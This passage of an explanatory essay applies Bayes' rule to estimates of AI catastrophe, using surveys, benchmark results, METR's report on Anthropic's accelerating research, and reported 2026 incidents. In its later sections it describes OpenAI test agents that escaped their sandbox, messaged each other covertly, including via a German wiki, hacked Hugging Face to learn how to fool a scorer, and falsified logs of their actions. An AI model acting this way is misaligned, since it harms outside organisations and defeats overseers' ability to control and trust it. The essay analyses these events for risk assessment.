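| 10% | 0.59% (5.9) | 0.15% (1.5) |
| 25% | 1.3% (13) | 0.27% (2.7) |
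| 50% | 2.6% (26) | 0.72% (7.2) |
| 75% | 3.8% (39) | 1.9% (20) |

Both methods have advantages. Averaging probabilities is right if she thinks that one of the two estimates is correct and that each is equally likely to be the correct one. It also ensures that her averages for extinction and for permanent dictatorship sum to her average for either outcome happening, which averaging log-odds does not guarantee.

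Averaging log-odds fits better with Bayes' rule. Suppose that she and the researchers later see evidence that both consider ten times as likely if catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. Averaging their log-odds gives the same result whether they do it before or after updating on the evidence. If they average probabilities instead, averaging first gives 20.7%, while updating first gives 17.7%.

Averaging log-odds is also much more sensitive to very small probabilities. If a change of format lowered the survey median from 5% to one in 20 million, the equal-weight average of probabilities would fall from 2.6% to 0.05%, but the probability obtained by averaging log-odds would fall from 0.72% to 0.0007%, a factor of about 1,000. An answer of exactly zero would make that result zero. So a reader who prefers log-odds needs more confidence that the people she consults can distinguish a probability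 of one in a thousand from one in a million.

Her estimate also depends on using the median. If averaging probabilities is the right way to combine two people's opinions, it should be the right way to combine 1,500, and she should use the mean answer. In the 2024 survey, the mean was 18.3% and the median was 10%, so using the mean would put her at 9.2% instead of 5%. A few people with extreme views can't move the median much, but it also doesn't reflect how worried the most worried quarter are.

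### What the weight should depend on

A reader who gives the survey a weight of 50% treats the researchers' collective judgement as being as reliable as her own. If she has spent only an afternoon on the subject, this seems to overrate her own judgement. A reader who has studied the arguments for years may reasonably give the survey less weight, since many respondents have hardly thought about the question and most of Field's sample didn't know one of the central concepts. Knowing how to build AI also helps little in judging how governments and companies will respond to it. A reader should also give the survey less weight if her 0.1% already reflects the fact that many researchers are worried.

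Unlike AI researchers as a group, superforecasters have a forecasting record, but mostly on questions that were settled within a year or two. Some of their habits, such as thinking carefully about base rates and avoiding overconfidence, should still help with questions about 2100. But they have no base rate for the arrival of machines more capable than people, and they get no feedback on whether they are applying those habits well. In the tournament, they also underestimated how fast AI would progress over the next few years. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that even skilled forecasters are limited in how well they can predict rare or unprecedented events.

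Even a perfect record on short-range questions would be little help in choosing between 0.38% and 3%. Suppose one forecaster gives a probability of 0.38% to each of a long series of unlikely events, and another gives 3%. Each time an event fails to happen, the result favours the lower forecast by a ratio of only 0.9962 to 0.97, or 1.027. About 86 independent events would have to fail to happen, with none occurring, to favour the lower forecasts by ten to one. Forecasters can build up such a record for coups or earthquakes but not for human extinction, and skill at forecasting coups may not carry over to extinction.

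There is therefore no formula for the weight, but some weights are hard to defend. A reader who gives the researchers no weight, and stays at 0.1%, has to explain why her own judgement is so reliable that she can ignore thousands of people who know the technology better. A reader at 50% who ignores the superforecasters' 0.38% has to give a similar explanation. A weight between about 10% and 75% seems reasonable for an ordinary reader. For someone starting at 0.1%, that range covers every result in the table, from 0.15% to 3.8%.

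### Asking the same people again

A reader who has averaged her estimate with the survey once shouldn't do it again each time AI Impacts publishes a new round. If she started at 0.1% and gave equal weight to a median of 5% in each of the 2016, 2022 and 2023 rounds, she would reach 4.4% by averaging probabilities, or 3.1% by averaging log-odds, even though the later rounds added little information to the first.

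Repeating the same survey mainly reduces sampling error, which is already small with 2,778 respondents. It can't correct errors the respondents share. When opinion changes, the new median should replace the old one in her calculation. Replacing 5% with 10%, at equal weight, raises her estimate from 2.6% to 5.1% if she averages probabilities and from 0.7% to 1.0% if she averages log-odds. Even this increase may be too large, given how little the mean moved.

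A survey of a different population can add more, provided its members formed their views independently. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) put AI Impacts' question, word for word, to 241 language models from 33 developers. Their answers averaged about 10%, close to the researchers' answers. But the paper warns that the models are probably repeating their training data, which includes the published polls of experts, so a reader who has already taken those polls into account should not change their estimate at all.

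## Benchmark scores and faster progress

A benchmark is a fixed set of tests, such as mathematics problems or programming tasks, used to compare AI models. When a new model scores far higher than the last one, that may be strong evidence that AI is improving fast. But it is much weaker evidence of catastrophe, because it affects that estimate only indirectly, by making something else more likely, such as powerful AI arriving soon.

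Suppose a certain score is 80% likely if powerful AI is near and 20% likely if it isn't, a likelihood ratio of 4. Suppose also that powerful AI has a 70% chance of being near if catastrophe is coming, and a 40% chance if it isn't, since many good futures also contain powerful AI. If the score has no other connection with catastrophe, then

P(score | C) = 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62

P(score | not C) = 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.44

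The likelihood ratio for catastrophe is 0.62/0.44, or about 1.4, which raises an estimate of 5% to 6.9%. A better benchmark would not raise it much further, because even proof that powerful AI is near would have a ratio of only 0.7/0.4, or 1.75, and would raise the original 5% to 8.4%.

People who agree about the score can still disagree about the second step. The table holds the score's ratio at 4 and varies only how strongly nearness is associated with catastrophe.

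| Powerful AI near, if catastrophe is coming | Powerful AI near, if not | Score's ratio for catastrophe | Posterior from 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 2.8 | 13% |
| 70% | 40% | 1.4 | 6.9% |
| 95% | 90% | 1.04 | 5.2% |
| 40% | 70% | 0.71 | 3.6% |

The first row might describe someone who thinks people could make AI safe if they had twenty years, so nearly all the danger comes from an early arrival. In the third row, powerful AI is already almost certain to arrive soon, so another high score adds little new information. The last row might describe someone who thinks an early arrival is safer, perhaps because a rogue system would have fewer computers to run on, and who should therefore find the same score mildly reassuring.

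The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 expert panel gave estimates of catastrophe for 2100 of 2% if AI progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. These estimates allow a rough check on the size of the second step. A reader who accepts both, considers slow progress three times as likely as rapid and ignores everything in between should estimate the probability of catastrophe at 4%. If she then sees evidence four times as probable under rapid progress as under slow progress, her probability of rapid progress rises from 25% to 57%, and her estimate of catastrophe rises to 6.6%.

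Each further step weakens the evidence again. The score may show only that AI will soon automate AI research, which may or may not lead to superintelligence. If both later steps have the 70% and 40% of the first example, the score's ratio falls from 4 to 1.4 and then to 1.1, enough to move someone from 5% to 5.5%.

Faster coding may also not be evidence that AI able to do anything a person can is near. In June 2026 Anthropic published figures on how much its models speed up its programming. Gary Marcus, in *No need to panic about Anthropic’s new blog*, accepted that the progress was real but argued that such AI will need new ideas, not just faster coding. Someone who thinks faster coding is equally likely whether or not such AI is near should not change her estimate of catastrophe because of the figures, however dangerous she thinks such AI would be.

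### Measuring the surprise

A record benchmark score can be evidence that progress is slower than expected. If the best model scores 40% and the trend points to 70% for the next one, a score of 55% sets a record but falls short of the trend. Someone who had extrapolated the trend should now think powerful AI is further off than they had thought. How much a result should change someone's estimate depends on what they expected, which most people never write down.

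In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the median superforecaster expected AI to win a gold medal in 2035 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. The median domain expert expected it in 2030. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to this result and to three benchmark scores.

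| What AI achieved | Superforecasters' probability | Domain experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

By Bayes' rule, the Olympiad result could raise a superforecaster's probability of any claim by a factor of at most 43, and an expert's by at most 12. But a forecaster who thought a gold medal had a 2.3% chance whether or not a catastrophe was coming should be very surprised by the medal without changing her estimate of catastrophe.

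A reader can use the same figures to judge whose view of AI to trust. The experts gave each outcome between 2.2 and 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters did. If the four outcomes were independent, together they would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. But the unexpectedly rapid improvement of language models largely explains all four, so a ratio nearer to 3 or 4 to 1 is easier to defend. The experts didn't do well either, giving the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, compared with the superforecasters' 9.7%.

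Neither group underestimates technological progress in general. Both expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be much cheaper by 2024 than it was, and both expected machines to be removing at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as they actually were. Over all 38 questions settled by mid-2025, the two groups were about equally accurate, and the typical individual did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend. The forecasters' underestimates of AI progress were specific to AI, which makes them more relevant to a forecast of AI risk than a general habit of caution would be.

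### The same report, read by different people

On 5 November 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a report on how fast Anthropic is improving its models, after spending eleven weeks with the company's internal data and staff. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR concluded that on well-defined tasks the models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it considered anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible. It was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training was not the cause, and guessed that the use of AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

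The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, made one of the largest revisions. At the end of 2025, it had moved its dates later. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* reported that the group's new model put superintelligence in 2034, and that its leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, thought progress was somewhat slower than in the scenario. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now all expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. By that they mean an AI so good that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than do without it. Kokotajlo had previously given such an AI a 50% chance of arriving before 2029, and Eli Lifland's median had been about 2030.

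The group can justify a large update because it had recorded its expectations. METR's estimates imply that AI alone makes Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast as it used to be. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the group's most aggressive, had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at less than 4%. To update, the group used its model to simulate many possible paths of AI progress and kept only those with a speed-up of about 1.7 in November. Half of those paths reach a superhuman AI researcher by February 2027. The group then also required a speed-up of only 1.2 in May, which removed many of the fastest paths and made the median date later.

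This applies Bayes' rule by simulation, so the result is only as reliable as the model. When a model assigns less than 4% probability to what happens, an unlikely path may have come true, or the model may be wrong. If the model is wrong, the surviving paths are a poor guide to 2027. Lifland and colleagues take this possibility seriously and list several possible errors without settling on one. They also report simpler extrapolations, most of which give dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. Several of these use Anthropic's own figures or its staff's reports about themselves, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

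Zvi Mowshowitz read the same report but made only minor updates. He explains in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that he had already made the major ones. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) He was surprised that so many people were surprised. Anthropic had already estimated accelerations of at least 1.5 and about 1.7 in its technical documents for two recent models. METR's estimate of 1.9, from Anthropic's internal benchmark index, added little for someone who had read and believed those documents.

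In *Quickly, There's No Time*, published a week later, Mowshowitz put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He was therefore less alarmed about that year than some of the people who had just changed their minds, and he worries that some of them are overreacting. He also thinks many of the large updates are late corrections. This resembles Carlsmith's complaint about people who wait for foreseeable news before they worry, but it applies less well to readers who distrusted the figures of a company about to sell shares. They had good reason to wait for an outside check, and for them METR's report was evidence about both the speed of research and Anthropic's honesty.

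Karthik Tadepalli raised his estimate and then lowered it part of the way. He first wrote an explainer that largely supported METR's findings. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026), he argues that people are updating too quickly. He points out that METR studied whether AI is speeding up AI research, but people who expect superintelligence to take decades usually doubt that faster AI research will produce it soon. They think the difficulty of collecting data in other fields will hold AI back. METR's report has no evidence about that, so a reader who shares their view can accept all of its numbers and barely change her estimate of when AI will surpass experts at everything.

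Tadepalli also calls people's updates suspiciously asymmetric. People who react strongly to good evidence of acceleration and weakly to evidence against it may be biased, but rational people often react this way too. Suppose someone gives a 20% chance to a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. She thinks there is a 4% chance that a report will find a large speed-up, which would raise her estimate to 60%. If the report finds nothing unusual, her estimate should fall only to 18.3%, because 0.04 × 60% + 0.96 × 18.3% is 20%. To show that she is biased, a critic would have to show that she fails to make these small downward updates, which should be far more common than the large upward ones.

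### Is research really accelerating?

Two months before METR's report, the writer Ramez Naam reached a calmer view from other data. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, he accepts that AI helps to improve AI, but asks whether each improvement helps enough with the next one to keep the process going. He estimates that this feedback would have to be 5 to 10 times as strong as it is now to sustain itself, let alone run away.

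Naam's best evidence is OpenAI's published data on how often its models complete its researchers' real tasks without human help. The models succeeded 86% of the time on tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. The longest tasks on which they succeeded 80% of the time took a person about 15 minutes, and July's results were much like those for the rest of the year. On METR's benchmark, an Anthropic model had succeeded 80% of the time on tasks that take a person three hours. Naam extrapolates from a general index of AI capability to estimate that the equivalent figure for OpenAI's model of that summer would be about four hours, 16 times as long as the figure from actual work. He grants that the tasks differ and the comparison is imperfect.

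Naam's figures and METR's can both be right. Naam's are about how much research AI can do alone, while METR's are about how fast a company improves its models when people and AI work together. Anthropic told METR that AI still contributes mainly as an assistant. A tool that fails at long tasks could still double a team's progress if the team gives it a great many short ones. Doubling the pace also falls well short of a self-sustaining process, so even if METR is right about the doubling, that doesn't show that Naam is wrong about the explosion.

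Whether an acceleration appears depends partly on which index is used and which models it includes. METR used Anthropic's version of a capability index published by the research group Epoch AI. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, guesses that the two versions give different results because Anthropic's contains more programming and multi-step tasks, while Epoch's depends more on advanced mathematics. He would watch Anthropic's more closely because programming matters more for AI that improves AI. METR's index also included models that Anthropic has not released. Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at public models can still argue that the pace has not changed, apart from a single jump in the spring.

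According to Infobae, METR warned that its index covers tasks whose answers are easy to check and may exaggerate the real improvement. It added that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast. These doubts mainly raise the denominator of the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing this result if nothing special is happening.

The cause of the speed-up is even less certain than its size, and it matters more for forecasts of an explosion. If AI caused the speed-up, better AI should speed research up further, but if Anthropic bought more computers, the gain will last only as long as it can keep buying them. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but Tadepalli objects that it did not rule out faster growth in the computing power researchers use for experiments. He cites a model by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt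 in which doubling the growth rate of this experimental computing power speeds up overall progress by a factor of 1.24 with no extra help from AI. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more computers, so Tadepalli expects AI and additional computing power to matter about equally.

Staff members' own impressions don't settle the matter. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees reported that the latest model made them up to 12 times as fast, but METR treated the polls as very weak evidence. In its May review of an Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) had already criticised a similar survey for its small sample, coarse questions and framing. Tadepalli calculates that if the speed-up were even sevenfold, Anthropic would rather dismiss 98% of its researchers than give up its best models, and he doubts that its researchers would agree to that. When OpenAI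 asked its own staff a similar question, the median researcher was willing to give up 40% of the team's headcount to keep the newest AI instead of an older model, which by Tadepalli's calculation implies a speed-up of only about 1.3 times. The two companies may differ, but much of the gap between the estimates probably comes from how the question was asked, as it did when tournament organisers asked the public about extinction in two formats.

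Some people think the dispute over acceleration has little to do with catastrophe. Noah Smith, who hosted Naam's essay on his blog Noahpinion, argues in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (2026) that AI will become superhuman in most fields within a fairly small number of years even at the current steady pace. He sees no obvious reason why an explosion would be more dangerous than that. If he is right, evidence for or against acceleration has a likelihood ratio near 1 for catastrophe. Lifland and colleagues would disagree strongly, because they think companies are not on track to make such systems safe by 2027. They and Smith could agree on the pace of research and still disagree strongly about whether people need the extra years that slower progress would give them.

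### When the measurement itself is doubtful

A high score can have causes other than high ability. Results on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out, depend on the harness, the software that manages a model's memory and moves while it plays. Someone who expected a low score with a plain harness learns little about the model from a high score with an elaborate one until they know how much of the difference is due to the harness.

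The score discussed earlier is 80% likely if powerful AI is near and 20% likely if not. If there is a 30% chance that the test is flawed in a way that makes a high score 80% likely regardless, the first probability stays at 80% (0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 80%), but the second rises to 38% (0.7 × 20% + 0.3 × 80%). The score's likelihood ratio for powerful AI being near then falls from 4 to 2.1, and its ratio for catastrophe falls from 1.4 to 1.2. So even without any disagreement about risk, a moderate doubt about the test removes nearly half the strength of the evidence on the log-odds scale.

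Tests also become less informative as models improve. METR measures the length of tasks a model can complete by how long they would take a skilled person, and it is running out of tasks long enough to challenge the best models. Once a model completes nearly every task in the set, it would probably score about the same whether it could handle tasks twice as long or ten times as long. That score can still refute someone who expected the model to fail. But the more common argument now is between people who expected success and disagree about whether progress is fast or extremely fast, and the score cannot help resolve it.

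Outsiders cannot see the measurements behind METR's report on Anthropic. The company could remove anything from the public version, and METR wrote that it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish's reply that the details were commercially sensitive and might show others how to go faster. Readers therefore have to treat the report largely as expert testimony. That testimony is more credible because METR's staff saw the data and have no shares to sell, but Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* notes that they disagreed among themselves on some points.

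### Should a surprised forecaster worry more?

In 2022, a group of superforecasters gave a median probability of 0.38% to human extinction from AI by 2100. They also gave a 2.3% chance to a development in AI that later happened. There is a respectable argument that they were wrong about AI and should therefore raise their extinction estimate too.

Suppose a superforecaster gave a 90% probability to slow AI progress, in which an AI had a 1% chance of winning Mathematical Olympiad gold by 2025 and extinction by 2100 had a 0.2% chance. She gave the other 10% to fast progress, in which the gold had a 14% chance and extinction a 2% chance. Her overall probabilities were then 2.3% for the gold and 0.38% for extinction, the same as the superforecasters' medians. After the gold medal, her probability of fast progress rises to 61%, and her estimate of extinction more than triples to 1.3%, which is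 still below the experts' 3%.

If she had given extinction a 0.38% chance under both slow and fast progress, the medal would not have changed her estimate. But some sceptics' low estimates apparently did depend on slow progress. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, found that the sceptics in their 2023 study relied on the assumption that the world usually changes slowly. A forecaster who relied on that assumption now has less support for her low estimate.

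The case against revising much starts from the same study. Its sceptics gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields, and a 0.12% chance of existential catastrophe by then. If catastrophe requires such AI, even proof that it is coming could raise their estimate only to 0.13%. The worried group gave such AI an 88% chance, so the same proof could raise their estimate of catastrophe from 20% to 23%. Both groups already expected such AI, so further progress towards it gives neither group much reason to change its estimate. Many sceptics doubted instead that AI would develop goals leading to extinction, or that even a very advanced system could easily kill everyone. An AI winning a gold medal in mathematics is poor evidence on either point. Learning that AI will come in 2035 instead of 2080 could still matter to the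 sceptics, but only if they think the extra 45 years would have made people safer.

The Forecasting Research Institute also checked whether the participants with the best short-run accuracy had higher or lower estimates of long-run risk, and found correlations close to zero. The pessimists didn't forecast better on the whole, so their accuracy is not a reason to switch to their estimates. But this isn't a reason for an individual forecaster to ignore her own surprises. Most of the 38 questions were not about AI benchmarks, and if she gave a 2.3% chance to what happened in AI, being right about the price of hydrogen doesn't make her view of AI more accurate.

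A forecaster who was surprised should therefore check how many of her reasons for a low estimate depended on AI improving slowly. If most did, tripling the estimate is reasonable. If she was relying on the difficulty of killing eight billion people, changing the estimate by a few percent of its value may be enough. Her next test comes in 2030, when the tournament will settle whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom has affirmed that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this 1% and experts 9%, so the result will favour the experts' forecast by nine to one if he has, and the superforecasters' by only 1.09 to one if he hasn't.

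## Incidents, warning signs and years without catastrophe

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its AI models could hack. Agents running on those models escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The attack forced an emergency response but did no major damage, according to 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI*. Fortune (2026) reported that month that the agents at first seemed to have been looking for the answers to their test.

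Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), two outside investigators from METR and one from Redwood, revised that account in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* after six days at OpenAI. They found that about 1,200 agents had discovered a way to exchange messages, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. About 700 of them joined the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible because of an unintended flaw in the test. They had already worked out how to produce the right answers, but they wrongly expected an automated scorer to check their methods. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. Their recorded reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as outside their assigned tasks. Some also tried to falsify the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the transcripts examined contained small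 falsifications.

The investigators had to leave much of the reading to AI tools that they describe as often unreliable, and their data was missing some of the agents' messages. Their account of the motive is still the best available, because they saw over a thousand unedited transcripts.

### How likely it was anyway

Nobody has measured how likely such an event was by the end of 2026, either if catastrophe is coming or if it isn't. So the table uses invented figures to show how three common interpretations of the incident would change a 10% estimate.

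| Reading | Probability if catastrophe is coming | Probability if not | Likelihood ratio | Estimate, from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents pursued unsanctioned goals, which good futures mostly avoid | 60% | 20% | 3 | 25% |
| OpenAI isolated the test badly, which could happen in any future | 60% | 50% | 1.2 | 12% |
| OpenAI isolated the test badly, and the failure led to pauses and new rules | 18% | 25% | 0.72 | 7.4% |

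The last row assumes that a serious response follows such an incident 30% of the time if catastrophe is coming and 50% of the time if it isn't. A reader who can't choose between the first two rows should average their probabilities, not their ratios. If she gives the two rows equal weight, the average probability of the incident is 60% if catastrophe is coming and 35% if it isn't, so the ratio is 1.7 and her estimate rises to 16%.

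The blogger Scott Alexander defends something like the first reading in Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident*. Companies train agents by rewarding them for completing tasks, and he thinks this gives them goals based on success, which they pursue in ways nobody intended. Alan Woodward, a professor of cybersecurity, takes the opposite view in Stokel-Walker (2026), *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*. He says the agent had "not gone rogue", because it was cheating on a task people had given it.

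The two sides disagree less than it seems. Alexander accepts that the agents were in a sense doing what they were told, but replies that misalignment was always going to look like this. In the best-known thought experiment on the subject, an AI that turns the whole world into paperclips is also following an instruction to make paperclips. The mathematician Olle Häggström makes the same reply in *Going rogue*. The dispute over whether to call the agents "rogue" is therefore mostly about the word. The likelihood ratio depends on how often agents would behave like this in futures that turn out well, and neither side gives a figure for that.

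Some facts could narrow the gap. Buck Shlegeris suspects that OpenAI had given some of the models no alignment training, which is meant to make a model act as its developers intend. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*, which reproduces his argument, calls this a guess that OpenAI had not confirmed. If he is right, the incident was about equally likely whether or not such training works, and people who cite it as proof that the training fails are overclaiming. CyberScoop reported that OpenAI later concluded that alignment had failed as much as security had, which makes it hard to blame the isolation alone. According to The Decoder, METR has called for investigators to trace such misbehaviour to its causes in training, and to ask whether an agent would have gone further in other circumstances. The answers would help a reader choose between the first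 two rows.

Poor isolation can also be a reason to raise the estimate, because it suggests carelessness. OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several earlier signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Suppose that an incident like this happens only at a careless company, and that the leading companies are careless in 80% of the futures that end in catastrophe and 50% of the others. The incident then has a likelihood ratio of 1.6 and raises a 10% estimate of catastrophe to about 15%, even if it reveals nothing new about the agents. Readers who blame the incident on carelessness should update less only if they think carelessness has little to do with how a catastrophe would happen.

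### What people said it did to their estimates

Few people gave numbers. The forum post *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones* reports a P(doom) of 5–15% before the incident, based mostly on gut feeling. It now describes a serious loss of control as the default outcome, but says society will probably be pushed off that path. It gives no new figure. If we assume, for illustration, a 60% chance of being pushed off the path and a 70% chance of catastrophe otherwise, the new estimate would be 28%. Moving from 10% to 28% takes a combined likelihood ratio of 3.5.

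The attack didn't cause the whole change in the estimate. The writer had also come to think that AI companies were more reckless and that less time remained, and no longer felt that because nothing like this had ever happened, it never would. That feeling had kept the old estimate below what the writer's reading supported, so part of the change corrects an earlier mistake, as in Carlsmith's account of his estimate.

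Alexander barely changed his mind, and says it is "hard for me to inhabit the worldview of people who updated on this". AIs had been cheating on tests for years and had recently become about as good as the best human hackers. Others had also expected such an incident. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, titled her article *The Hugging Face hack was just a matter of time* (2026). Barry (2026), of the research group Epoch AI, explained in *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* that benchmarks and expert assessments had already suggested that the best models could carry out such an attack.

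A model that can hack won't necessarily try to, so someone who knew only the benchmark scores could still learn something from the incident. But earlier tests had also measured how often models try to cheat. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Model Hacks Into HuggingFace During Cybersecurity Evaluation*, cites tests by the British government's AI Security Institute in which one Anthropic model tried to cheat 7.8% of the time and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 12.6% of the time. A reader who knew both the hacking scores and these rates had little reason to be surprised by the incident.

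The computer scientist Cal Newport was not surprised either, and he is far less worried than Alexander. He argues that the test requires getting around restrictions and breaking into servers, so most people have little to worry about personally. Alexander and Newport both expected something like this, so neither had much reason to change his estimate, and their reactions don't show how far apart those estimates are.

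Other people sounded alarmed without saying how much the attack changed their estimates. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety company Apollo Research, told CBS News that it is clear evidence that nobody knows how to build such agents safely (*The OpenAI-Hugging Face hack was just the beginning, experts say*). In *OpenAI’s disconcerting hack of HuggingFace*, Marcus says the attack should be a wake-up call, though he points out that OpenAI had switched off safeguards that might have prevented it. Someone whose estimate was already high could say the same things without changing it.

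### What an event reveals and what it causes

An incident reveals something about what AI systems and companies were already like. It can also prompt people to act, which changes the future risk. These two effects often move risk estimates in opposite directions, and people who argue about whether an incident was "bad news" may each be considering only one of them.

A thought experiment separates them. If a reader learned about the attack in confidence and knew that nobody else ever would, she would have the same evidence about the agents, but no new law or pause would follow. If OpenAI had instead faked the attack and everyone believed it, the hoax would provide no evidence about the agents but could still lead to new laws. Häggström reports that some academics did think the incident was a publicity stunt, a view he rejects. Alexander adds that a company seeking attention would be unlikely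 to invent an incident that made it pause training.

The table shows how one incident can affect three readers' estimates of the chance of catastrophe. Each reader multiplies her probability that AI is dangerous enough to cause a catastrophe by her probability that it will cause one if it is that dangerous.

| Reader | Probability that the danger is real | Probability that a real danger ends in catastrophe | Overall estimate |
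|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure of the danger, expects a strong response | 50% → 70% | 20% → 15% | 10% → 10.5% |
| Unsure of the danger, expects a weak response | 50% → 70% | 20% → 19% | 10% → 13.3% |
| Already convinced, expects a strong response | 95% → 96% | 20% → 15% | 19% → 14.4% |

The most worried reader becomes less worried, because she already believed nearly everything the incident revealed but had not expected the response. Daniel Kokotajlo may be an example. The employees' July letter made him more hopeful about humanity's survival. Alexander puts the increase in his estimate at a single-digit number of percentage points, and agrees with that increase. The letter appeared about a week after OpenAI admitted responsibility for the attack. If the attack helped bring about the letter, it also caused some of the increase.

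Officials reacted quickly. On 3 August the leaders of a US House cybersecurity subcommittee asked Sam Altman for a briefing, and fifteen Republican state attorneys general demanded that OpenAI preserve its data, according to Digital Spirits' *What Makes a Warning Shot?* Two members of Congress introduced an AI Kill Switch Act, and one of them, Ted Lieu, cited the incident, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #179 Part 2*. Besides pausing some training, OpenAI announced changes to its research infrastructure, testing and monitoring, which Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* describes as the least the company could do.

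The incident deserves credit only for responses that would not have happened without it. Politicians had been working on AI bills before July, and Alexander warned early on that it might be too soon to attribute the good news from Washington to the hack. A response may also fail to address the danger. Rules that make companies isolate their tests better would help prevent a repeat of the July incident, but would do less about an AI that people have chosen to connect to many other systems.

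An incident can also do harm if companies learn from it to keep quiet. Wijk and colleagues say they worried that their report might discourage developers from inviting outside investigators next time. They say this worry affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their conclusions.

A strong response to a warning sign should lower a reader's estimate only if she had not already expected it. Before July, the forum post's writer thought catastrophe unlikely partly because politicians and the public would react once frightening things happened. Someone with that view already expects a strong reaction, so only a weak one should change her estimate, by raising it. Digital Spirits lists several earlier events that produced little reaction, among them a hack of nine Mexican government agencies carried out largely with AI. A reader who had noticed this had good reason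 to expect little from Congress in August, and so had more reason to be encouraged by what happened.

### How much another incident adds

At the end of July, Anthropic reported three incidents of its own, going back to April, in which its models had broken into outside organisations during tests. Meta revealed another on 6 August. OpenAI's technical report later that month described agents attacking the company's own internal networks. Researchers then found that OpenAI agents had been using an obscure German wiki as a message board since May and had left about 18,000 messages there, according to CBS News.

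Someone who multiplied in a new likelihood ratio for each disclosure would soon be close to certain of doom. That would be a mistake, because the disclosures are mostly evidence for one underlying claim, that companies' current methods tend to produce agents that break out when they are poorly guarded. Suppose that this claim has a 90% chance of being true if catastrophe is coming and a 60% chance if not. Suppose also that each disclosure is 80% likely if the claim is true and 20% likely if it is false. For n disclosures, the likelihood ratio for catastrophe is

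(0.9 × 0.8ⁿ + 0.1 × 0.2ⁿ) / (0.6 × 0.8ⁿ + 0.4 × 0.2ⁿ)

| Disclosures | Likelihood ratio | Estimate, from 10% | Estimate if each counted separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.32 | 12.8% | 12.8% |
| 2 | 1.45 | 13.9% | 16.2% |
| 3 | 1.49 | 14.2% | 20.4% |
| 5 | 1.50 | 14.3% | 30.9% |

The ratio can't exceed 0.9/0.6, or 1.5, however many disclosures arrive, because after a few of them the tendency's existence is no longer in doubt. The remaining uncertainty is mostly about whether the tendency leads to catastrophe, and another incident of the same type does little to reduce it.

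The formula treats all disclosures alike, which isn't quite right. Anthropic's were more informative than another one from OpenAI would have been, because they counted against the theory that OpenAI was unusually careless. But Anthropic found the incidents by searching its records after OpenAI's announcement. When many companies start looking for old incidents at once, a cluster of disclosures is likely even if agents have become no worse. The number of incidents will also grow as companies run more agents. If they run ten times as many and break-outs rise tenfold, the rate per agent has not changed, although the total danger may have.

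The German wiki went unnoticed for months, so it is better evidence about detection than about the agents' inclinations. The attack on OpenAI's own networks may matter more than either, because an AI that controlled the systems its developer uses to watch it would be much harder to stop. The attack fell outside the period Wijk and colleagues were allowed to investigate, so no comparable independent account of it exists.

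A different type of incident could justify a much larger update. The Foundation for American Innovation's *On the Loose* (2026) points out that the agents in July stayed on OpenAI's computers and did not copy themselves elsewhere. They were trying to fool an automated scorer and showed little sign of planning against the people in charge. If an agent copied itself to outside computers and hid from its developers for weeks, that would be evidence about claims that the disclosures of July to September did not settle.

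### What quiet years are worth

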